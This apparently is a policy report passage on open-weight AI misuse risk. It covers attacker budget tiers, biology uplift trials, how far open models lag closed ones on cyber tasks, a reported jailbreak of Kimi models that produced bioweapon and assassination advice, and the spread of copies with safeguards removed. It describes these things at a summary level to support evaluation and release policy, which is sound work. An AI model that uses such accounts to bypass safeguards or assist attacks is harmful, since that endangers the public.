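OpenAI's assumed budget was much larger than the Princeton team's (a million dollars is about 28,000 times $36), but it produced a smaller gain in hacking. This is partly because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively to use tools, so more training added little. OpenAI also counted a capture-the-flag challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded, so its starting scores already included some of the gain that the Princeton team got from retrying. OpenAI's challenges were also harder.

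The two studies together show that a budget alone doesn't fully describe an attacker. A rule must also specify what the attacker can spend the money on and how many attempts they get. A model that withstands an expensive attack may still fail against a cheap one, because the developer may have spent millions on training and overlooked a better way to use the model. Wei and colleagues recommend increasing the number and length of attempts until the score stops rising, which any developer and nearly every attacker could afford to do.

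### RAND's tiers

Developers can borrow descriptions of attackers from computer security. In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, sorted attackers into five tiers to help AI companies protect their weights from theft. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) applied the same tiers to the theft of research secrets.

| Tier | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
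|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, company insiders |
| 4 | 100 specialists | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups |
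| 5 | 1,000 leading specialists | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

An attacker doesn't have to steal open weights, so they could put the same resources into altering the model. Judged by budget alone, OpenAI's simulated attacker belongs in the fourth tier, but OpenAI doesn't specify how many people or how much time the attacker has.

RAND warns against relying on cost to describe state attackers. A government that already owns hacking tools and infrastructure can mount one more attack for much less than it would cost someone starting from nothing. The same would apply to a government or company that already had a large computing cluster and a team that trains models.

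RAND chose a single scale for simplicity, and attackers in each tier can do everything that those in lower tiers can. This suits a company deciding how strong its security should be. It is less suitable for judging what a model adds to an attacker's abilities, because money, technical skill and scientific knowledge don't always increase together.

### Zhang's separate measures

Zhang avoids this problem by rating each of his six attributes separately. His scheme has four levels for operational infrastructure, meaning the equipment and facilities an attacker already has, and five for each of the others. That allows 12,500 different attackers. The levels for money and time are:

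| Level | Money | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under $1,000 | Under a day |
| 2 | $1,000 to $50,000 | A day to a week |
| 3 | $50,000 to $1 million | A week to a month |
| 4 | $1 million to $10 million | One to six months |
| 5 | Over $10 million | Over six months |

Zhang based the money levels on what real attacks have cost. Nearly all of the 40 jihadist plots in a study of Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its programme to make the nerve agent sarin. Zhang acknowledges that the evidence for the highest levels is limited.

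The evidence on time comes partly from 272 terrorism cases in the United States. A quarter of the plots took 20 days or less to plan, and another quarter took at least 286 days. For hacking, Zhang used the time intruders spend in a network before anyone notices them, a median of 14 days in 2025. This leaves out the preparation before a break-in, so he treats it as only a rough guide.

Zhang puts OpenAI's test at the fourth money level, so the simulated attacker has at least 20 times as much for computing alone as nearly all of the European plotters had for everything. The budget is much smaller than Aum Shinrikyo's, although the cult also had to pay for chemicals, buildings and staff.

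One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone, with less than $1,000, several months and access to a shared university laboratory. Another is a criminal group of five that wants to make money within a week. The group has up to $1 million and good technical skills but knows little about its target. Both could be called "moderately capable", but Zhang suggests a different test for each. Because the researcher already knows the science, the test would be whether the model helps with planning. For the criminals, it would be whether the model supplies the missing knowledge about the target.

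The scheme makes assumptions visible, but gives no guidance on which of the 12,500 attackers to worry about. A developer could fill in all six attributes carefully and still choose an attacker that its model is sure to withstand. Zhang also proposes an outside audit of the profiles, which would make such a choice easier to spot.

### What developers say about attackers

Zhang also collected every description of an attacker in the safety policies that twelve developers had published by April 2026. He looked at hacking and at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Four developers (Cohere, Naver, Nvidia and xAI) described no attacker at all. Anthropic described attackers for these weapons but not for hacking.

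Most of the other descriptions are too vague to test. Google DeepMind refers to "low to medium resourced actors" and Meta to "low and moderate skill actors", and Zhang points out that such labels don't define the difference between one skill level and the next. Amazon is a little more specific about hacking, describing someone with an undergraduate's understanding of it. Two teams following the same policy could give their simulated attackers very different resources and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

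The coding company Magic comes closest to a testable description, and is the only company in the survey to name a sum of money. Its policy describes a malicious attacker with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, who spends three months and $1 million on computing and has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. An evaluator could build a test from this, but would still need to put a number on "substantial chance".

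The developers in the survey mostly keep their models closed. Zhang found that major developers of open-weight models, including DeepSeek and MiniMax, have largely not published descriptions of the attackers they have in mind, even though they can't correct a bad assumption after release.

### One model, two verdicts

OpenAI's hacking results show how much the choice of attacker matters. OpenAI extrapolated from gpt-oss's scores and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional-level set. Suppose a model fails the release test if an attacker can use it to reach 75 percent, and each attempt costs $5. The 367 attempts would cost $1,835 per challenge, so the model would pass against RAND's first-tier attacker, who has $1,000, and fail against the second-tier attacker, who has $10,000.

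Now suppose the second attacker has to work on a live system, where hundreds of failed attempts would probably alert the owner. The model passes again, even though the attacker has just as much money. OpenAI similarly thinks a well-resourced group could make that many attempts while searching open-source code for flaws on its own machines, but that the number would probably deter anyone trying to stay hidden on somebody else's network.

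Researchers who design safeguards also have to choose what the simulated attacker can do. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) tests a defence only against attackers with far less computing than the developer used to train the model, on the grounds that a better-resourced attacker could train a separate harmful model anyway. It also excludes attacks that bypass or replace the protected part of the model. In *A Few Steps Further* (2026), the attacker controls the data, the training method and the number of training steps, so a defence that passes the first test could still fail this one.

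### When an AI assistant supplies the skill

Skill may be the hardest part of a budget to hold fixed, because attackers can increasingly get it from an AI assistant. The Princeton agent improved itself without expert advice, and Wei and colleagues argue that such methods could help less sophisticated attackers. OpenAI also used an assistant, o3, to create training material by inserting errors into laboratory procedures, a job that would otherwise have required someone who understood the procedures.

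AI assistants may also save time. Zhang cites an Anthropic report in which experts found the company's Claude Mythos Preview model useful for speeding up and broadening biological research. He included the two shortest time levels, under a day and under a week, partly because AI might shorten the preparation for an attack.

An AI assistant probably can't replace every skill equally well. Wei and colleagues point out that hacking gives clear feedback, since an attempt either gets in or doesn't, and an agent can use that feedback to improve even if it understands little at the start. Fine-tuning is similar because an agent can run a test after each change and see whether the score went up. Laboratory work is slower and harder to check. Zhang draws on research into past weapons programmes that found practical know-how to be a major obstacle, and much of that know-how is hard to put into words.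 An assistant may therefore make up for an attacker's lack of programming skill well before it can make up for a lack of laboratory skill.

If a model passes only because the simulated attacker doesn't know how to fine-tune it, the result may not hold once better assistants arrive. OpenAI's test is less vulnerable because it assumed a skilled attacker from the start. But it also assumed that this attacker couldn't train a comparable model from scratch, which becomes less safe to assume as assistants improve and computing gets cheaper.

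A developer could give every simulated attacker expert skill in machine learning and limit only their money, data, time and knowledge of the dangerous subject. More models would fail this test, including some that today's amateurs couldn't misuse.

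## Trials of what people achieve with a model beyond public sources

A fixed-budget test measures how dangerous a skilled team can make a model, but not whether an amateur who downloads the resulting model gets further with it than with a search engine. The most direct way to measure that marginal uplift is to give people a task and compare how they do with and without the model.

### How an uplift trial works

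Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they worry about, often students with little training in biology, and divide them at random into two groups. One group can use the model and the internet, while the control group can use only the internet. Random assignment should make the groups about equally able and motivated, so a large difference in results probably comes from the model.

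Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so participants do harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills, answer exam questions, or write a plan that experts grade without knowing whether the writer had access to a model.

People use the word "uplift" for several things, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends describing each trial by its AI system, outcome, participants and comparison group. If undergraduates did no better in a laboratory with a 2025 model, that result is weak evidence about how trained virologists, or people using a 2026 model, would do.

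Two groups would rarely score the same even if the model had no effect. Researchers therefore report a 95 percent confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. They call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would seldom produce one that large. A trial's power is the probability that it will find a significant difference when the model has an effect of a given size.

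### The trials of 2024

The first controlled trials asked people to plan an attack on paper. RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model, as Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) RAND found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. If the models had made no difference, chance would still have produced a gap at least as large as the one observed 64 percent of the time. The models dated from the summer of 2023 and sometimes refused to help, so the trial partly tested their safeguards. With 15 teams, it could have detected only a very large effect.

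OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students the same year, using a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards. On a ten-point scale, the model raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant. If experts do benefit more, it may be because they ask better questions and notice more of the model's mistakes.

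### A trial in a real laboratory

A written plan doesn't show whether its author could carry it out. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site tested this in a hands-on laboratory trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Earlier public trials of this kind had been short or had at most ten participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

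The participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks covered skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence, but used only harmless materials. Nobody taught them the methods, so they had to find out what to do and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked.

Researchers randomly assigned 77 people to the group with AI models and 76 to the group with the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block hazardous questions. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

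The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with models (5.2 percent) and five without (6.6 percent) completed all three.

| Task | Difference with models, in percentage points | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | −1.4 | −9.9 to 6.9 |
| Growing cells (core) | 13.6 | −1.8 to 28.1 |
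| Assembling DNA (core) | −2.8 | −14.9 to 9.2 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 6.3 | −5.2 to 17.8 |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 4.2 | −8.6 to 16.9 |
| Measuring RNA | 3.8 | −5.6 to 13.4 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The closest was in growing cells, where 69 percent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80 and 63 percent, a significant difference.

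There are other signs that the models helped a little. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The researchers later pooled all five tasks and estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the overall pattern as "a positive trend".

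Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the eight weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

### A trial with written questions

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect in work done entirely on a computer. (This is not the Zhang who proposed the scheme for describing attackers.) Researchers from the AI company Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley gave biology novices eight sets of difficult tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours.

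Access to models raised average accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, a roughly 3.5-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer with and without a model.

On a test of practical virology, novices scored 28 percent with models and 5 percent without them, while experts without AI scored 22 percent. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so these results don't show that a model makes a novice as capable as a virologist.

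Models made no clear difference on a long virology design exercise, where the control group scored 0.58 and the group with models scored 0.53. The researchers had given everyone the published paper the exercise was based on, and they suspect this left the models with little to add. If they are right, models help on other tasks partly by finding knowledge that is already public. The evidence is weak because the researchers also left out part of the participants' instructions by mistake.

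### Why the results differ

Better models can't be the main explanation, because both trials offered OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, for at least part of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Extra time can't be either, because people in the laboratory had up to 156 hours.

The difference between written and laboratory tasks explains more. A model can answer a written question on its own, and the person only has to accept the answer. Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49 percent by itself, while novices with models scored 25 percent. Growing healthy cells, by contrast, requires a person to handle them without contaminating them and to notice when something has gone wrong.

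The participants also differed. Some in the written trial had experience testing or prompting language models, whereas the laboratory trial gave everyone a four-hour introduction. Two-fifths of the laboratory participants who had access to a model never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped the model diagnose a failed experiment.

The written trial could also detect smaller effects than the laboratory trial, where each person either completed the core tasks or didn't, and only nine of the 153 did. Ten people answered most of the written trial's question sets, switching between working with and without models, so each person's results could be compared across many questions. The results are precise for those ten people but are weak evidence about novices in general.

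The contrast also depends on whether one measures the effect as a difference or a ratio. In the written trial, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points, slightly less than the 13.6-point gain in growing cells. The written result looks far larger as a ratio because the control group's accuracy was near zero. A release rule would have to specify whether it limits the ratio or the difference.

### Whether practical skill is a reliable barrier

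A reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND weakens the case for reading the laboratory result as evidence that AI can't replace tacit knowledge, or practical know-how. Many people read it that way, and if they were right, a developer could worry less about what a model knows. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes the reanalysis, in which researchers went through the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models.

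In the DNA task, participants had to choose the right components and method before starting any hands-on work. The reanalysis found that only 29 people used an approach that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 percent) succeeded. The original analysis had counted 56 people with models as requesting the correct materials, so the 12 successes made practical skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several components and then used the wrong ones.

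The models often gave bad advice at this stage. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so they think a new trial could find more uplift. The 41 percent is an upper estimate of how people would do with good advice, because those who picked a workable approach may also have been better in the laboratory than those who didn't.

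In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) also warn against relying on inexperience to prevent misuse. They argue from their team's laboratory experience that the simplest route to biological misuse takes only basic skills. The laboratory trial supports them on one point, the difficulty of growing cells. Experts had expected this to be hard to learn without a teacher, yet more than half of the control group managed it using only the internet.

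The trial also gives reason for caution about this argument. More than nine in ten people in each group failed to complete the core tasks, even though Active Site supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials.

Automation may lower the barrier further. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, Turner (2026) discusses AutoDNA, a Chinese laboratory in which AI agents turn written requests into experiments. Human experts built and stocked the laboratory and fixed some of its failures. Turner notes that the work doesn't show that a novice could use such a laboratory for anything dangerous.

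### Developers' own trials

Developers run uplift trials before release and often report them in system cards, documents that describe how they tested a model. Zhang and colleagues say that Anthropic's trials found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a bioweapon, and that this finding contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. They add that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants.

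More recent trials have included experts. In Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with doctorates did about twice as well on a written virus-reconstruction task with the model as with the internet alone. The 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that experts planning a catastrophic biological scenario scored significantly higher with AI (0.64 out of 1) than without it (0.37), though even the best plans were not fully workable.

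Gupta and colleagues describe a much larger trial that Amazon ran on a model it had not yet released. In it, 527 people with limited relevant training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Most of the scenarios involved a lone attacker with $7,500, while the nuclear scenario involved a smuggler with $75,000. Some participants used the model from the start. Others wrote their plans using only the internet, and some of them later revised those plans with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the model.

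Amazon decided in advance that an improvement would count as "material uplift" only if it was statistically significant and equal to at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revised ones. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Yet experts rated the model's instructions as expert-level in 19 percent of the biological plans and 68 percent of the radiological ones. Amazon's rule flagged only one of the four fields, but a rule against expert-level instructions might have stopped the model in all of them.

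Amazon's standard is lenient in that a model would pass if it greatly helped beginners write a plan but did little to improve existing plans, even though an attacker starting from nothing needs only the first kind of help. In at least one field, the model made one kind of plan significantly better and the other significantly worse, so the two effects can differ.

After the trial, Amazon trained the model further to resist harmful radiological requests and updated the filter around it. The model then passed a retest. For an open-weight release, the first result would be more relevant, because an attacker could run the model without the filter and try to undo the training.

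### How a null result can hide a harmful effect

The laboratory trial's main result showed no significant difference, but this doesn't mean that the models had no effect. Suppose 1,000 novices attempt a project as hard as the three core tasks. At the control group's rate of 6.6 percent, 66 would succeed with the internet alone. The best estimate is that models would reduce this number by 14. But the interval for the difference runs from −9.9 to 6.9 percentage points, so the data are also consistent with 69 more successes, which would roughly double the total.

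Hong and colleagues had expected the tasks to be much easier, with 19 percent of the control group and 40 percent of the model group finishing. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only about 36 percent power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. This means that if the models had raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent, nearly two out of three such trials would have found no significant difference.

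By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a trial would need about 315 people in each group, four times as many as this one had, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that increase. The number needed grows as success becomes rarer. Detecting a rise from 1 to 2 percent would take about 1,800 people in each group, and a rise of that size would matter a great deal for an attack that could kill millions.

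A release rule should therefore limit how high the interval for a model's effect can reach, instead of just requiring a non-significant result. If the limit were 5 extra successes per 100 people, the models in the laboratory trial would fail, because the interval reaches 6.9. With a limit of 10, they would pass. If the rule required only a non-significant result, they would pass however high the interval reached, and a developer could improve its chances of passing by recruiting fewer people.

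The trial still rules out the very large effects on novices that some had feared from mid-2025 models, at least under its conditions. Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, writes in an essay for METR (2026) that the result surprised most specialists and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk.

### What an uplift rule for open release would need

The rule would first have to specify the baseline. Active Site blocked its control group from using any AI, so its trial measured what models add to ordinary internet access. To measure what a new open-weight model adds to those already available, researchers would need a third group using an older open-weight model.

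The task should also be as close to the real harm as safety allows. A trial that only asks for written plans doesn't test whether people can carry them out. The laboratory trial included practical work, but it left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the steps separately rather than as one project. Since finishing is so rare, tracking intermediate steps can show that a model helped when a count of successes would not. But people may get further with a model and still never finish.

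Someone also has to decide how much uplift is too much, and Hong and colleagues say there is no consensus on this. Amazon's limit of a tenth of the scale is clear, but there is no obvious reason to apply it to every kind of weapon. Amazon also tested only people with limited training. Righetti considers trials with teams of experts essential, but much harder to run.

In trials of open-weight models, participants should use the model as an attacker would, with its refusals removed and useful tools added. Turning off a company's filters, as in the laboratory trial, is only part of this. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

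Timing is the biggest practical problem. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Righetti proposes a large trial about every six months, with quicker tests of each model in between. If a trial finds a danger, the developer can strengthen the safeguards. He says this approach works only if a release can be at least partly reversed, which rules out open weights.

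An open-weight developer would have to finish the trial before releasing the weights. It could save time by relying on a trial of a closed model with similar abilities, since closed models usually reach a given level months earlier. But a trial only measures what people can do with a model at the time. Users get better at prompting, and new tools make models easier to use, so the developer would have to leave a margin for what people may be able to do with the same weights several years later.

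## Evidence from open-weight models already in circulation

Trials and experiments take months, and people keep downloading open-weight models in the meantime. Researchers can study a released model at full size and see what real users do with it, whereas most experiments on removing knowledge from models used small ones. But they have no control group, because they can't observe the same period without the release.

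### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The lag is the time between a closed model first reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured it with an index of general ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. A closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

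In computer security the lag looks about twice as long. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a study for Epoch AI, examined Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which scored 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, the highest of any open-weight model at the time. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list the closed models just below and above it: GPT-5.4 at 157 in March and GPT-5.5 at 162 in April. They warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

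In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a slightly shorter lag in July. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier. On a long simulated attack, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives estimates for other abilities.

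| Ability | Date of estimate | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index | December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| General index | May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Lee and Barry |
| Short cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4 months | AISI |
| Long simulated cyberattack | July 2026 | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |

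Some of the disagreement is about timing. Raschka's figure grows by one day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. It was 64 days on November 4, when Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 93 days a month later. Lee and Barry did their comparison in October, before those weights were public.

The measured lag between open and closed models also depends on the test. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on a test of detecting software flaws, slightly ahead of the closed Claude Mythos 5 at 83.8 percent, so this test alone would show no lag. On a test of turning flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0 percent.

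All these lags count from the day a closed model became public. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so open-weight models may be further behind the best existing systems than the table shows.

By December, open-weight models' lag behind closed models in cyber had hardly changed, but they had become more capable. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks. Mythos 5 dates from June, five months before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. In July the institute had been unsure whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that closed models made in the spring. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results largely confirm that they would, though neither model completed the hardest network.

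In October, Moonshot said it had reduced its new Kimi model's ability to carry out cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). The model still matched the best closed models from June. Outsiders can't tell whether the reduction had very little effect or a large one, because they have no otherwise identical model without it for comparison.

### What Kimi K3 could do

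On July 23, AISI and CAISI, its American counterpart, released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the most detailed official test of an earlier Kimi model. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights by July 27.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading closed US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for developing attacks from 41 known browser flaws | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
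| Flaws where the model gained full ability to run its own code | Not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |

The network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it and gave it a way in. However, the simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

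The average therefore understates what an attacker who keeps trying could get from the model. If each attempt has a one in ten chance of success, ten attempts give a 65 percent chance of at least one success. AISI estimated that a run of this length cost $46 with GLM-5.2. At that price, ten attempts would cost $460, which is within the budget of RAND's lowest tier of attackers, though the price for Kimi K3 may differ. But one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

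Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the tasks. The closed models did better partly because the institutes tested them without the outer safeguards that the public versions have. For someone who can't get past those safeguards, the most useful model may already be an open-weight one, even if it is months behind the closed ones.

### Biological questions

The joint assessment covered only cyber. CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 examined how the model responded to sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered them more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than other Chinese models. Public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to stop a model from refusing, often made its answers less detailed.

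CAISI scored the answers for compliance and detail, not accuracy. A fluent but wrong answer would count against the model as much as a correct one, so the test measures the model's safeguards rather than how dangerous its answers are. CAISI also left the model's refusals in place. GLM-5.2 scored 91 percent on a general exam of graduate-level science, which includes biology, and three leading closed models scored between 91 and 96. A lack of general scientific knowledge is therefore unlikely to make the model safe, but the exam doesn't measure the specialised knowledge that matters for weapons.

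The non-profit SaferAI judged the same model more harshly than CAISI did. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks, and that the model refused none of the tasks it was given. The results differ partly because SaferAI and CAISI used different tasks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber questions but never refused to develop an attack when the task had no malicious framing.

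Also in July, the British security company Mindgard found that it could bypass the safeguards of two Kimi models, K2.6 and K3 Swarm, which then gave advice on making biological weapons and carrying out assassinations. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told the BBC that a model in this state will "freely offer up recommendations" on other harmful subjects, according to Albanian Daily News' *Chinese AI tool Told Researchers How to Make Bioweapons* (2026), which carried the BBC's report.

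Mindgard emailed Moonshot on July 27 and again a week later. Moonshot got in touch only after the BBC asked it for comment in September, according to *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (bdnews24.com, 2026). Moonshot said it welcomed outside scrutiny and had begun an internal review. It told Mindgard that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" in its own tests.

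Both companies could be right, because a model can refuse nearly every ordinary request and still comply with a determined tester. The press coverage also doesn't establish that the advice would have worked. Researchers jailbreak closed models too, so the finding is weaker evidence about open weights than the headlines suggest. But unlike the developer of a closed model, Moonshot can't fix the copies that people have already downloaded.

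### Copies with the safeguards removed

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of how criminals use altered models, found 11,598 models with their safeguards removed among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face. People uploaded 42 of these altered models in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025. Hugging Face had flagged about one in six of them as not suitable for all audiences.

The altered models were downloaded about 179 million times in total, an average of 15,461 each. A few models account for much of this. The tenth most popular had 2.6 million downloads, so the top ten together had at least 25 million. Downloads overstate the number of users, since one person or automated system may fetch the same file many times. Many users want fiction, frank medical answers or simply fewer refusals.

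A newer count shows how the models spread after somebody alters them. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 12,360 Hugging Face pages connected with removing safeguards:

- 8,164 offered compressed copies, which need less memory to run.
- 3,471 offered original altered models.
- 547 offered blends of several models.
- 178 offered harmful training data.

There were more than two compressed copies for each original, so deleting the original would leave most of the supply available. The researchers also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended such models, so users don't even have to choose one themselves. The total is close to that of the 2025 study, but the two teams searched and counted differently, so this doesn't show that growth has stopped.

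These figures are mainly about refusals. They show that once a safeguard is easy to remove, thousands of people will remove it and share the result, so others can use the modified model without repeating the work. They don't show that anyone has restored knowledge that a developer filtered out, since few of these models had knowledge filtered out in the first place.

### Recorded misuse

Few cases of serious harm from open-weight models are publicly documented. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Even this attack may not have involved an open-weight model, because an open-source agent can run on a closed one.

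Evidence from tests that open-weight models could cause harm is clearer than evidence that they already have. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks exploited flaws whose fixes Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. This was research at Epoch AI, and a criminal would still have to get victims to visit a malicious website.

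When Anthropic announced its closed model Claude Mythos Preview in April, some commentators predicted disaster if criminals obtained it. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert treated the release of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model he considered comparable, as a test of those warnings. More than a month after its weights came out, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. A wave of disclosures of critical software flaws, known as "Black October", followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted to being nervous about it.

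A month with few attacks is weak evidence that a model is safe, because a month is a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool. A month with many disclosed flaws is also weak evidence of harm, since defenders often find them first. eWeek reports that Z.ai itself has published a list of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. A surge of disclosures could therefore come before a surge of attacks or help to prevent one.

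The cases involving closed models are better documented:

- In autumn 2025, Anthropic reported the first large spying campaign that AI had conducted almost entirely by itself, according to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026).
- In September 2026, Anthropic published a report covering eight months of misuse of its models. It included five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons, as Gounder (2026) explains in *Anthropic report*. Anthropic blocked those users.

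The number of known cases depends on how easily misuse can be detected as well as on how much of it there is. Anthropic found the scientists because their conversations passed through its servers. If they had run Kimi K3 in their own laboratory, no company would have been watching and there would probably have been no report. The known cases therefore don't show that attackers prefer closed models.

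### How each release changes the next decision

Under a marginal rule, every capable open-weight release makes the comparison more lenient for the next model. Scores on the test of turning browser flaws into attacks roughly illustrate this. GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent in June, and Kimi K3 scored 32 percent in July. GLM-5.3 scored about 54 percent in August, though Z.ai reported that figure itself and its setup may have differed from the institutes'.

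Suppose a rule allowed each new model to score up to 10 points more than the best existing open-weight model. Kimi K3 would pass with a gain of 8 points, and GLM-5.3 would fail with a gain of 22. But if Z.ai published GLM-5.3 anyway, the next developer could release a model that scored 60 percent and pass with a gain of 6, even though that score was 36 points above June's best. Small gains add up even when every developer follows the rule, and one developer who ignores it raises the limit for everyone who follows it.

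The lag also limits how long a single developer can delay public access by withholding its weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed frontier when Moonshot published it, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind at its release. If Moonshot had kept its weights private and the next developer had released an equally capable open-weight model with Amazon's 175-day lag, the public would have waited another 111 days. A faster developer would have shortened that delay.

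AISI describes the few months by which open-weight models lag closed ones as preparation time, in which defenders can use the strongest closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* gives this delay too little weight when it takes the progress of open-weight models as a reason to stop arguing about access to one closed model. A few months are useful when the remedy is a software update, but less so against a biological threat, where better defences may take years.

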